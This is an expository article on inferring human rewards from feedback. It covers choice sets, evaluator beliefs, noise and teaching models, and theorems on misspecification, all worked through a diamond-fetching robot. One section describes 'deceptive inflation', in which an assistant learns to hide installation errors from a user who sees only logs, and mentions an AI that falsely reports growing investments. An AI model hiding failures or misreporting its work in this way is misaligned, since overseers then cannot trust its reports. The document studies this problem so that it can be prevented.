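Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for choosing this formula. Many patterns of choice are possible for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The Boltzmann model is the one with the highest entropy, which roughly means that it assumes nothing else about her. A wider margin gives a smaller β. This is a good argument if her departures from the best option have no further pattern, but if they do, the designer has to add that pattern to the model.

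### What the person chooses among

The sum in the denominator runs over everything she could have chosen. When the robot shows her two objects, the designer knows what belongs in the sum. For most other feedback the designer has to guess, and also has to decide what each option means for the robot's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues work this out for many kinds of feedback, including these:

| Feedback | What she could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
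|---|---|---|
| Comparison | either of two runs | the run itself |
| Demonstration | any run she could have performed | the run itself |
| Push on the robot's arm | any push | the planned path, bent to pass through the new point |
| Switching the robot off | off, or doing nothing | standing still from now on, or finishing the planned run |
| Instruction in words | any instruction | a random run that fits the instruction |
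| State of the room | any state she could have brought about | the histories that would have led to it |

For example, suppose the robot is pushing a rock towards the goal area and the user switches it off. Standing still is worth 0, and delivering the rock is worth −1 if she wants diamonds and +1 if she wants rocks. With β = 1, she switches the robot off with probability 0.731 if she wants diamonds and 0.269 if she wants rocks, so the robot's belief that she wants diamonds rises from 0.5 to 0.731. If she does nothing, the same calculation raises its belief that she wants *rocks* to 0.731. That is reasonable if she was watching, but if she was in the kitchen, she had no choice to make, and the robot's belief should have stayed at 0.5.

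*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this sort of error. In the paper's example, a shop stocks an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts and a cheap, dull pack that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that believes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

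In a subtler case from the same paper, a simulated person demonstrates routes on a grid with a goal square and some lava. She considers only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the place where you finish. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it also considers a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. When the person walks through lava to reach the goal, the robot infers that she rejected the lava-free route, although she never considered it.

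Freedman and colleagues point out that if the person does something outside the assumed set, the robot can at least detect that its model is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. If the set is too large, the robot can't detect the error this way.

Even with a correct list of options, the designer must decide what counts as one option. Suppose the user takes a diamond from a tray with two diamonds and a rock. If the designer counts three options, her choice raises the probability that she wants diamonds to only 0.815, because someone who wanted rocks and chose carelessly could have picked either diamond by accident. If the diamonds are interchangeable to her and the designer counts two options, the probability is again 0.881. The difference is small with two diamonds, but it can be large with a thousand nearly identical routes.

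### What the person knows and can see

People choose according to what they believe will happen. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk.

The same problem arises when people judge the work of an AI system without seeing all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend the Boltzmann model to cover this. The evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file or a photograph, and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that the history s lies behind it. If G(s) is the total reward of a history, she compares averages:

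$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_s B(s \mid o_1)\,G(s) - \sum_s B(s \mid o_2)\,G(s)\Big]\Big)$$

Suppose the user judges the robot's work from photographs. One shows an empty goal area, which she values at 0. The other shows something shiny there, which she thinks is a diamond with probability 0.9 and a painted rock with probability 0.1. She values a diamond at 1 and a painted rock at −1, so she values the second photograph at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and prefers it with probability 0.69. The object is actually a painted rock. A system that assumes she sees everything will attribute her preference to the painted rock and infer that painted rocks are worth 0.8.

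Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. When a package doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she isn't suspicious enough, standard training on her comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors, which they call *deceptive inflation*. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the assistant does its job less well in order to look good, for instance by filling the log with details the user didn't want. They prove that if the evaluator's observations depend deterministically on what happened, and the policy that looks best to her isn't actually the best, then that policy must have at least one of these faults.

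Making the learner more capable doesn't solve this problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every robustly capable agent ends up reporting what the evaluator would believe instead of what is true.

What if the designer does know B? In the photograph example, unlimited comparisons then establish one equation:

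$$0.9\,G(\text{diamond}) + 0.1\,G(\text{painted rock}) = 0.8$$

The true values, G(diamond) = 1 and G(painted rock) = −1, satisfy the equation. So do 0 and 8, and a robot that settled on those values would look for paint to put on rocks. The user's answers can't distinguish the two solutions because the objects look the same to her. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons determine the total reward of each history up to a constant and any differences that the evaluator's beliefs average away. If nothing is averaged away, only the constant is undetermined, which is harmless. If the user can pick up one object and confirm that it is a diamond, her answer fixes G(diamond) at 1, and the equation then gives −1 for the painted rock.

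They tested the idea on four small simulated cases of the software assistant. Ordinary training failed in all four, and training with the correct belief model found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, since their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

The drawback is how much the designer has to write. For every possible observation, B assigns a probability to every possible history, and B differs from person to person. Lang and colleagues add that in complex environments people don't form beliefs about the whole state of the world anyway.

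*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, the handful of properties she cares about. The designer specifies the features, how strongly each one is present in every possible behaviour, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present in what she observes. Only the weights she puts on the features are unknown.

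In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, with unknown weights r₁ to r₄. Her ratings give four equations:

$$r_1 + r_4 = -3, \quad r_2 + r_4 = 1, \quad r_3 + r_4 = 0, \quad 3r_2 + 2r_4 = 4$$

The solution is −2, 2, 1 and −1. Alice likes non-linear storytelling and a bit of fear, and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. Four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any other story.

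The method can also cope with some mistakes. Suppose an evaluator rates pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. If she notices no vulnerabilities in the others, no equation contains the weight for vulnerabilities, so even a reward function that favours them can fit her ratings perfectly. If she then rates one more example and notices a vulnerability in it, her rating provides the missing equation. The vulnerability she overlooked then does no harm, if the designer knows she overlooked it.

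Lang and Forré argue that a belief model is worth writing only if it is easier to specify than the reward itself. They show how this can fail with a belief model that has a single feature, "goodness". This model fits any evaluator, since one can always describe her as believing that a certain amount of goodness is present. But to write down how much goodness each behaviour really contains, the designer must already know the reward, so in this case the critics are right that the burden only moves. Features such as "contains a syntax error" are better because the designer can specify them without knowing how much the evaluator minds syntax errors.

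Lang and Forré also prove that the designer doesn't need the evaluator's exact belief model. Any model will do if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system.

### What the person compares

The Boltzmann model needs a number for each option. When people compare short clips of behaviour, this number is usually the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip.

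Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that partial return leaves out where the clip ends. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for a diamond in the goal area at the end of the run. Two clips start from the same position. In one, the robot pushes a diamond one square closer to the goal area. In the other, it pushes the diamond into a pond and can't get it out. Neither clip contains any reward, so both have a partial return of 0, and the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one.

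They propose to use *regret* instead. Write V*(s) for the most reward that anyone could still collect from position s. If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

People then prefer the first clip with probability σ(regret₂ − regret₁), so they are more likely to prefer the clip with less regret. The useful push has regret 1 − (0 + 1) = 0, and the push into the pond has regret 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. The predicted probability that people prefer the useful push is therefore σ(1 − 0) = 0.731.

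The two models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return. In these settings, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of the decision, so buying the ticket counts as a mistake even when it wins.

Knox and colleagues' main theoretical result is that the regret model is identifiable. This means that if people compared every pair of clips of some fixed length infinitely often and answered exactly as the model predicts, every reward function that best fit their answers would have the same optimal policies as the true one. The model is identifiable because a clip made up of optimal actions has zero regret and any other clip has positive regret. The preferences therefore determine which clips are optimal, and those clips contain all the optimal actions.

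They also show three ways in which partial return can fail:

- **Answers without noise.** An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning and of losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth taking, and if the prize is 9, it isn't. Someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her answers can't tell the system which to choose.
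- **Runs of different lengths.** Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every step turns the cost into a bonus of 1, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. But the addition raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no comparison changes.
- **Clips of one step.** The discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, has no effect on a single step. Comparisons of single steps can't reveal it, although it often changes the best policy.

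Partial return does better when people compare whole runs of the same fixed length and their choices are noisy. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the choice probabilities then determine each run's total reward up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy.

For language models, the choice between the regret and partial return models often makes no difference. If a rater compares two complete answers to the same prompt and nothing follows, the regret model reduces to partial return because both answers start from the same place and end the conversation. The two models differ when the conversation continues. For example, a clarifying question may be the best possible response even though it gives the user nothing yet.

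The regret model requires more from both the person and the designer. The person must recognise good play, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. The system must calculate V* for each candidate reward, which requires a model of how the world works. The identifiability theorem also doesn't apply if people compare something other than regret, although Knox and colleagues did find that regret predicted their volunteers' choices better. They suspect that people can express either kind of preference, and that training or interface design affects which one they give.

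### How noisy the person is

The noise in people's choices carries information, as the gamble above shows. How often people pick the worse option is the only evidence a comparison gives about *how much* worse it is. If the user picks the diamond 88.1 per cent of the time, β times the difference in value is 2, so the difference could be 2 with β = 1, or 1 with β = 2. This ambiguity is harmless with a single kind of feedback, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what the robot should do.

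When a system combines several kinds of feedback, β determines how much weight each one gets. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from them together, gives each its own setting. In one of its robustness tests, the model assumes β = 5 for comparisons and 10 for demonstrations, and uses another constant for how readily people stop the robot. The simulated people actually choose between clips with β = 0.01. On the diamond robot's scale, assuming a β of 5 would turn one answer into a probability of 0.99995 instead of the correct 0.505.

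The simplest error in this part of the model is a wrong value of β. A worse one is to treat a regular habit as noise. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can wait or work, and working lowers her utility by 1. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a rational person who cares about the paper writes it on the first day. Alice waits until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, the model fits the whole sequence with a high level of noise, and the probability returns roughly to its starting value. A second model, which allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person gives immediate losses much more weight than later ones, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

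*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a richer model that combines three kinds of mistake. An agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out the wrong action by accident. The researchers showed people animations of an agent making such mistakes and asked them to guess its goal. In one puzzle, the agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors but wastes a key and can no longer reach it. Viewers inferred the goal as soon as the first door opened, and so did the three-part model, even without goal confusion, which this puzzle was too simple to need. The Boltzmann model's guess shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one still within reach. In another puzzle, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "pear" and gets as far as "paer". People took this for a spelling mistake, but the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability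 to "reap", which takes fewer moves from there.

The three-part model matched people's guesses best overall in both puzzles, but the Boltzmann model did slightly better in the gem puzzle when the only mistakes were slips of action.

### Whether she is answering or teaching

So far the user has acted as if nobody was learning from her. Someone who knows that the robot is watching may behave differently. *Showing versus Doing* models a demonstrator who chooses her demonstration j for what an observer will conclude from it:

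$$P(j) = \frac{b(j)^\alpha}{\sum_k b(k)^\alpha}$$

Here b(j) is the probability the observer would assign to the true reward after seeing demonstration j, assuming that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The sum is over every demonstration k she could give. A larger α means she tries harder to teach.

Suppose the user can fetch a diamond at her feet or walk past several rocks to fetch one further away. If she takes the nearby diamond, an observer would be 60 per cent sure that she wants diamonds, since she might have picked up whatever was closest. If she takes the distant one, the observer would be 95 per cent sure. With α = 1 she takes the distant diamond 61 per cent of the time, and with α = 5 she takes it 91 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes she is only fetching diamonds, and not also trying to show what she wants, may wrongly infer that she prefers longer walks.

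*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) puts both kinds of behaviour on one scale. Its *literal* human follows the Boltzmann model for the task itself, while its *pedagogic* human follows the same model for a modified reward that also gives credit for teaching a robot that takes her literally. A constant κ sets how much teaching counts.

This part of the feedback model requires the designer to specify one extra number, but its formula may oversimplify how people teach. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) reviews evidence that people teach simple concepts almost optimally by example, but cautions that they don't teach as ideal Bayesian agents would. Praise is a particular problem because a trainer who says "good" at each step in the right direction means "keep going". A learner that counts each "good" as reward may learn to walk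 in a circle, collecting praise on every lap and never finishing the task.

### What happens when the system has influenced her

The feedback model from the beginning, P(D | Θ, S, A), includes the agent's action A. The usual Boltzmann formula omits A, which amounts to assuming that the agent's action affects the answer only through the options the agent offers.

Suppose the user always picks whichever option the robot shows first, and the robot showed diamonds first in all three questions. She would have said "diamonds" three times whatever she wanted. Her answers have probability 1 under both rewards, so the correct posterior stays at the prior of 0.5, but the Boltzmann model gives 0.998.

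Few people are that extreme. Suppose she is distracted half the time, independently for each question, and picks the first option when she is. Otherwise she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If diamonds come first, she says "diamonds" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.881 = 0.940 when she wants diamonds and 0.560 when she wants rocks. After three such answers, the robot should believe with probability 0.826 that she wants diamonds. If diamonds come second and she still picks them, she wasn't distracted, so that one answer is enough for a probability of 0.881. A designer who has thought about the order of the options can write this model in a line or two, and can also have the robot vary the order.

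The designer has to think of order effects before she can model them, and order is only one of many ways a system might affect an answer. Others include wording, timing, flattery and false information. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages a client's money and tells her that her investments are growing when they aren't. They leave such cases out of their analysis by assuming that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world. They also assume that the evaluator has no changing internal state, such as a mood, that could affect her answers.

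If the system changes what she wants, adding a term for A isn't enough, because there is no longer a single fixed Θ to learn. Even milder changes are hard to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* discusses earlier work on a robot that helps someone while she is still finding out which options she likes. That work assumes that she either is noisily optimal or always takes the option that has seemed best so far.

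### Christiano's argument about mistakes

Christiano argues against all this with a thought experiment. Suppose the designer had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to extract any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, and very hard even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy world, because the table doesn't show which of her choices would be mistakes. Asking what the human brain optimises doesn't help, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success. He therefore doubts that mistakes are any easier to model than behaviour as a whole, except in narrow domains.

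Much of the work of writing a feedback model is easier than Christiano's argument suggests, because the designer chooses the question. The model only has to predict which of two objects the user will point to when the robot holds them up, whereas a complete model of the user would also have to predict how she drives and votes. The designer wrote the list of options, can make sure that she sees both, and can shuffle them. The designer still has to specify what she compares and how noisy her choices are. Christiano is right that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, since no amount of data settles it, but deciding that "she meant the diamond and misspoke" is much simpler than developing a theory of human irrationality.

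His argument is much stronger where the answer depends on what she believes. A choice between two plans for a city is as simple a question as a choice between two stones, but her answer depends on what she expects each plan to do to rents, traffic and her own street. A feedback model that could correct for her errors would need to represent those expectations, and narrowing the question doesn't reduce how many of them it has to cover. The other hard case is the system's influence on her, since a capable system may find ways of affecting her that nobody thought to include in the model.

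The concession about narrow domains, however, is a little too generous. The standard noise model was wrong about Alice, who had only two possible actions and nine days, and the Boltzmann model failed in a puzzle with three gems. The Boltzmann model also fails for the user who always picks the first option, even when the domain is one question with two answers. A small domain does make it feasible to write a better error model. The three-part model of mistakes has the same structure in both puzzles, and the researchers only had to add a few details for each, such as which misspellings are likely. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they designed the animations to contain the kinds of mistake the model covers, and they scored the model against viewers' guesses. Real users may make other mistakes.

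## What an error in the feedback model costs

Since no feedback model is perfect, the designer needs to know how much a small error in it can distort the inferred reward. If the distortion is also small, the designer can start with the Boltzmann model and improve it over time. Two mathematical papers appear to give opposite answers to this question.

### Errors that stay in proportion

Suppose the user is more careless than the designer thinks. A diamond is worth θ to her and a rock −θ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1. The designer assumes β = 1, which implies that a user with θ = 1 says "diamonds" 88.1 per cent of the time. This user's θ is 1, but her β is 0.693, so she says "diamonds" only 80 per cent of the time. After many answers, the robot picks the θ that makes them most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It solves σ(2θ) = 0.8 and gets θ = 0.693, so it underestimates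 how much she prefers diamonds but still fetches them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study such errors in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an answer has true probability p and the model assigns it q, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible answers, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. In the example it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.881) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.119) = 0.027. They measure the error in the reward by the squared difference, which is (1 − 0.693)² = 0.094. Their main theorem connects the two measures:

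$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

Here θ* is the true reward and θ̃ is the inferred one. π* is how the person acts in situation s, and π̃ is how the model predicts she will act. The left side averages over the data she might produce, and the right side averages over the situations she encounters. The constant c depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. In the example c is about 0.31, so the theorem limits the squared error to 0.17, and the actual value is 0.094.

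The theorem bounds the *squared* error, so to halve the bound on the error itself, the designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter of its value.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. One is that the correct model would recover a single true reward from the same data. The other, *strong log-concavity*, means roughly that once an action starts becoming less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. For example, raising the value of chocolate should never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, in which moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If a robot sees someone move up in this problem, two separate ranges of θ explain it, and a small change in the person's behaviour could make the estimate jump from one range to the other.

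They also work out the limit for particular biases. If a person misjudges the probabilities of where an action will take her, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the size of the misjudgement, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and γ the discount factor. In one of their test worlds, which has five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, this multiplier is 100,000, so although the limit is linear in the size of the misjudgement, it is far too loose for a designer to rely on.

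### Errors that ruin the inference

The same paper proves that a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any problem with continuous actions, any model and any recorded data, there is a way of behaving that is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every reward, and that makes the recorded actions the most probable ones. If people behave that way, the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

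In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes her preference. If θ is near 0, she wants low numbers, and if it is near 1, she wants high ones. She picks 1, so the robot infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with a θ below 0.001 are irrationally attracted to a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, their overall behaviour almost matches the model's predictions. She could be one of these people, in which case her θ is near 0, not near 1 as the robot inferred.

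Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the recorded actions exactly. It would also be easy to expose here, because with a narrow enough interval, such a person would mostly pick low numbers if the robot watched her again.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They ask whether it would be safe to optimise the inferred reward, so they use a different measure, the *STARC distance*. It removes differences between two rewards that never affect which behaviour is better, scales both to the same size and compares them. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all behaviours identically, 1 means the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 means the rewards are unrelated. A small distance limits how much the user can lose if the robot pursues the inferred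 reward.

Their first theorem describes exactly which errors are harmless for models such as Boltzmann rationality. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one only if the person always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of hers. The careless user meets this condition because she behaves exactly like a user with β = 1 and θ = 0.693, and that reward ranks everything as hers does. In general, a wrong β is harmless by this measure.

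That reassurance holds only if the robot infers the whole reward this way. Suppose the designer adds a hand-written penalty of 0.8 for using the battery. The robot now leaves the diamond where it is, because it estimates the diamond's value at 0.693, although its value to the user is 1.

Other errors can do serious damage even when they are small. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, no bound on how far people's behaviour departs from the model, however small, guarantees a STARC distance below 1. For example, a user with θ = −0.01 very slightly prefers rocks, and the model predicts that she says "diamonds" 49.5 per cent of the time. If she habitually says it 50.5 per cent of the time instead, the robot infers θ = 0.01 and wrongly concludes that she prefers diamonds.

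They also prove that a wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, can lead to a reward at least as bad as an unrelated one. Suppose the user can walk straight to a diamond or go through a shed, and compare two possible rewards:

- **Reward A** gives 1 for the direct route and nothing for the route through the shed.
- **Reward B** also gives 1 for the direct route, but entering the shed costs 196 and leaving it earns 200.

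The user's discount factor is 0.98. Under reward B, the shed is worth −196 + 0.98 × 200 = 0 to her, so she behaves the same way under both rewards. The robot assumes 0.99 and plans with it, which makes the shed worth −196 + 0.99 × 200 = 2. It should therefore walk straight to the diamond under reward A and go through the shed under reward B, but it cannot learn from her behavior which reward is hers. This ambiguity would be harmless if the robot used the right discount factor.

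A similar problem arises if the designer is wrong about how the person's actions work. Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid, where a person who steps right lands directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person behaves identically under them. But a robot that never slips earns 1 for stepping right under the first reward and −1 under the second.

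### Why the two answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure error. Here are the careless user and the nearly indifferent user under both measures.

| What the model gets wrong | True θ | Inferred θ | Squared difference | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her β is 0.693, not 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.094 | 0 |
| She says "diamonds" one percentage point too often | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |

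Skalse and Abate criticise the squared difference between rewards because it can be tiny when two rewards are opposites and huge when they are equivalent. Hong and colleagues admit a related limitation. They measure error in the reward itself because some environments amplify small differences between rewards, so they can't bound how badly the robot might behave without knowing where it will work.

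A drawback of the STARC distance is that it doesn't measure how much the user cares. If θ is −0.01, a robot that brings a diamond instead of a rock lowers her reward by only 0.02. But a user with θ = −1 and β = 0.01 would give the same answers, and the same mistake would lower her reward by 2.

The guarantees in the papers also differ. Hong and colleagues average over the data a person might produce and assume that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Skalse and Abate require the guarantee to hold for every reward under consideration, so one pair of rewards like those for the shed breaks it. They say that considering fewer rewards could sometimes avoid their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them.

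If the robot considers only rewards for diamonds and rocks in the goal area, it cannot infer a reward of 200 for leaving a shed. The inference is more robust because the designer has already specified part of the reward by listing what could matter. This partly supports the critics, although the list is still easier to write than the reward itself when the designer knows what might matter but not how much.

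### When the designer assumes the wrong bias

The theorems show which errors could be harmful, but not how much harm ordinary human biases cause. Researchers studied the second question between 2019 and 2022, mostly in small simulated worlds.

Hong and colleagues used three grids in which a person could settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3. The robot did not know the goal's value, and moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, while others cared too little about the future. In both cases, a small error in the model led to a small error in the inferred value. The same held in a landing game where the robot inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

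They also recorded ten real people playing a version of the game. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. Starting with a model of a near-perfect pilot, they gradually blended in more of the imitator. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate, with no sign of a sudden failure.

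This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the robot had to infer only one number and every improvement moved the model directly towards the true behaviour. A designer who doesn't know the true behaviour may fix one bias but leave another, or may overcorrect.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a wider range of biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They simulated people so they could compare the robot's conclusions with a known reward. In 20 randomly generated worlds, the robot had to find the right reward among 64 candidates. When the robot assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. Using the wrong model worsened the robot's inferences by much more than they varied from one correctly modelled bias to another.

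A correctly modelled bias often helped. At some strength, every bias except an uneven response to gains and losses made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so the robot learned almost nothing. Its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for a pure guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Because their behaviour depended on their reward, the log loss fell to 0.690.

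The model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was often good enough, and that even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

### The short-sighted person, worked by hand

An example from Chan and colleagues shows how inferring a reward from someone's behavior can be worse than inferring nothing. A person on a five-by-five grid can go to a reward at the top or a reward at the bottom, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4. She looks at most four steps ahead, so from her starting square she sees only the bottom reward. She goes there, and a robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward is unlikely to be much smaller than the top one.

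Suppose the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1, and ignore the grid's holes, slips and discounting. The robot starts with 25 equally likely combinations of rewards. With β = 1, its model gives a person probability σ(b − t) of going to the bottom when the top reward is t and the bottom reward is b. That probability is σ(−3) = 0.047 for the true combination, and the probabilities for all 25 combinations add up to 12.5. After the robot sees the person go to the bottom, its posterior for the true combination is therefore 0.047/12.5 = 0.004, down from 0.04.

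A robot with the correct model knows that she can't see the top reward. It learns only that the bottom one isn't 0, because otherwise she would have had no reason to go there. This leaves 20 combinations.

| | Before watching | Boltzmann model, one trip | Boltzmann model, three trips | Short-sighted model, any number of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top reward is larger | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
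| The two are equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Bottom reward is larger | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| True combination | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.05 |

If the robot had ignored her and chosen at random, it would have earned her 2.5 on average. After watching her, it goes to the bottom and earns 1, and more data makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

The robot with the correct model would also go to the bottom if it had to act at once, since its expected values are 2.5 for the bottom and 2 for the top. But it can still learn. Suppose the person, who chooses the larger reward and breaks ties at random, next starts from a square where she can see both rewards and goes to the top. This robot now gives a probability of 0.75 to the top reward being larger and 0.25 to the two being equal. After the same four trips, the Boltzmann robot still gives a probability of 0.67 to the bottom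 reward being larger, because it treats the trip to the top as noise.

### When the designer assumes the wrong options

Freedman and colleagues compared different errors in a robot's model of what a person could have chosen. In four simulated worlds, they generated pairs of lists, one of the demonstrations the person could give and one of those she could give according to the robot's model. They then measured how much less reward the robot earned with the model's list than with the correct one, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2.

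The median loss was zero for every type of error. The robot usually behaved well enough anyway, so a designer who ran a few tests would probably have seen nothing wrong. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the human's options plus a better one, but 2.06 when each list contained options missing from the other and only the robot's list contained the best one. In the worst case, the loss was 24.7.

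The worst cases arise when a person chooses the least bad of several bad options. Suppose the user wants diamonds but can reach only a pile of two rocks and a pile of three. She picks the pile of two as the less bad option. The robot doesn't know about the pile of three and thinks she could have taken a single rock or a diamond instead. If those had been her options, then with β = 1 a user who wants diamonds would pick the two rocks with probability 0.042, and a user who wants rocks would do so with probability 0.705. Starting from even odds, the robot therefore assigns probability 0.94 to her wanting rocks. With the correct list of options, it would have assigned probability 0.73 to her wanting diamonds.

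Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, because this makes such reversals less likely. But a longer list also makes errors harder to detect.

### When the designer assumes that the user is teaching

Milli and Dragan show in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that it is safer for a robot to assume that a person isn't teaching than to assume that she is. Suppose a robot needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who is just walking somewhere uses the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it isn't. Someone who is teaching always uses the grass if it is allowed, to show that it is. The robot starts with even odds and sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes that she is just walking, it gives a probability of one third that the grass is allowed. If it assumes that she is teaching, it rules this out completely, which is far too strong a conclusion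 if she wasn't teaching.

They prove that this asymmetry is general. Let U(human, robot) be the payoff that the two share. A *literal* human is simply doing the task, and a robot is literal if it assumes that she is. Then

$$U(\text{teaching}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{expects teaching})$$

The first inequality holds because teaching is defined as behaviour that helps a literal robot at least as much as simply doing the task would. The second holds because a literal robot is, by definition, the best possible partner for a literal human. So overlooking teaching is safer than wrongly assuming it.

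Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had walked across a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. Some participants earned points only for themselves, while others were also teaching a learner which colours were safe. The literal robot did better even with the people who were trying to teach.

This was surprising because the teaching model predicted people's behaviour fairly accurately. Milli and Dragan found evidence for one explanation, that people differ in how much they teach, which does more harm to a robot that relies on teaching than to one that doesn't. But letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They conclude that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about what people want.

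The same thing happens in the example of the short-sighted person. Before the first trip, the Boltzmann robot assigns probability 0.5 to her going to the bottom. After three trips, it assigns 0.84 to her going there again from the same square, which is a good prediction. But the probability it assigns to her true reward has fallen from 1 in 25 to about 1 in 66,000.

### How an engineer would notice

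An error in a written reward often shows up as strange behaviour, such as an agent pushing the same diamond in and out of the goal area. The engineer can then read the reward and find the error.

The robot that misreads the short-sighted person goes to the bottom reward, as she does, so an engineer who compares the two would think the robot has learned its task. This is a general danger, because the robot chooses a reward that explains the person's behaviour, including her mistakes. The person might notice that she never gets the larger reward, but only if she knows it is there.

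The engineer can look for a pattern in the cases the model predicts badly. Random slips should be about as common from one starting square as from another. If the person seems careless only when the larger reward is far away, she probably isn't careless. But to find this pattern, the engineer has to think of checking distance and must have watched her start from several squares.

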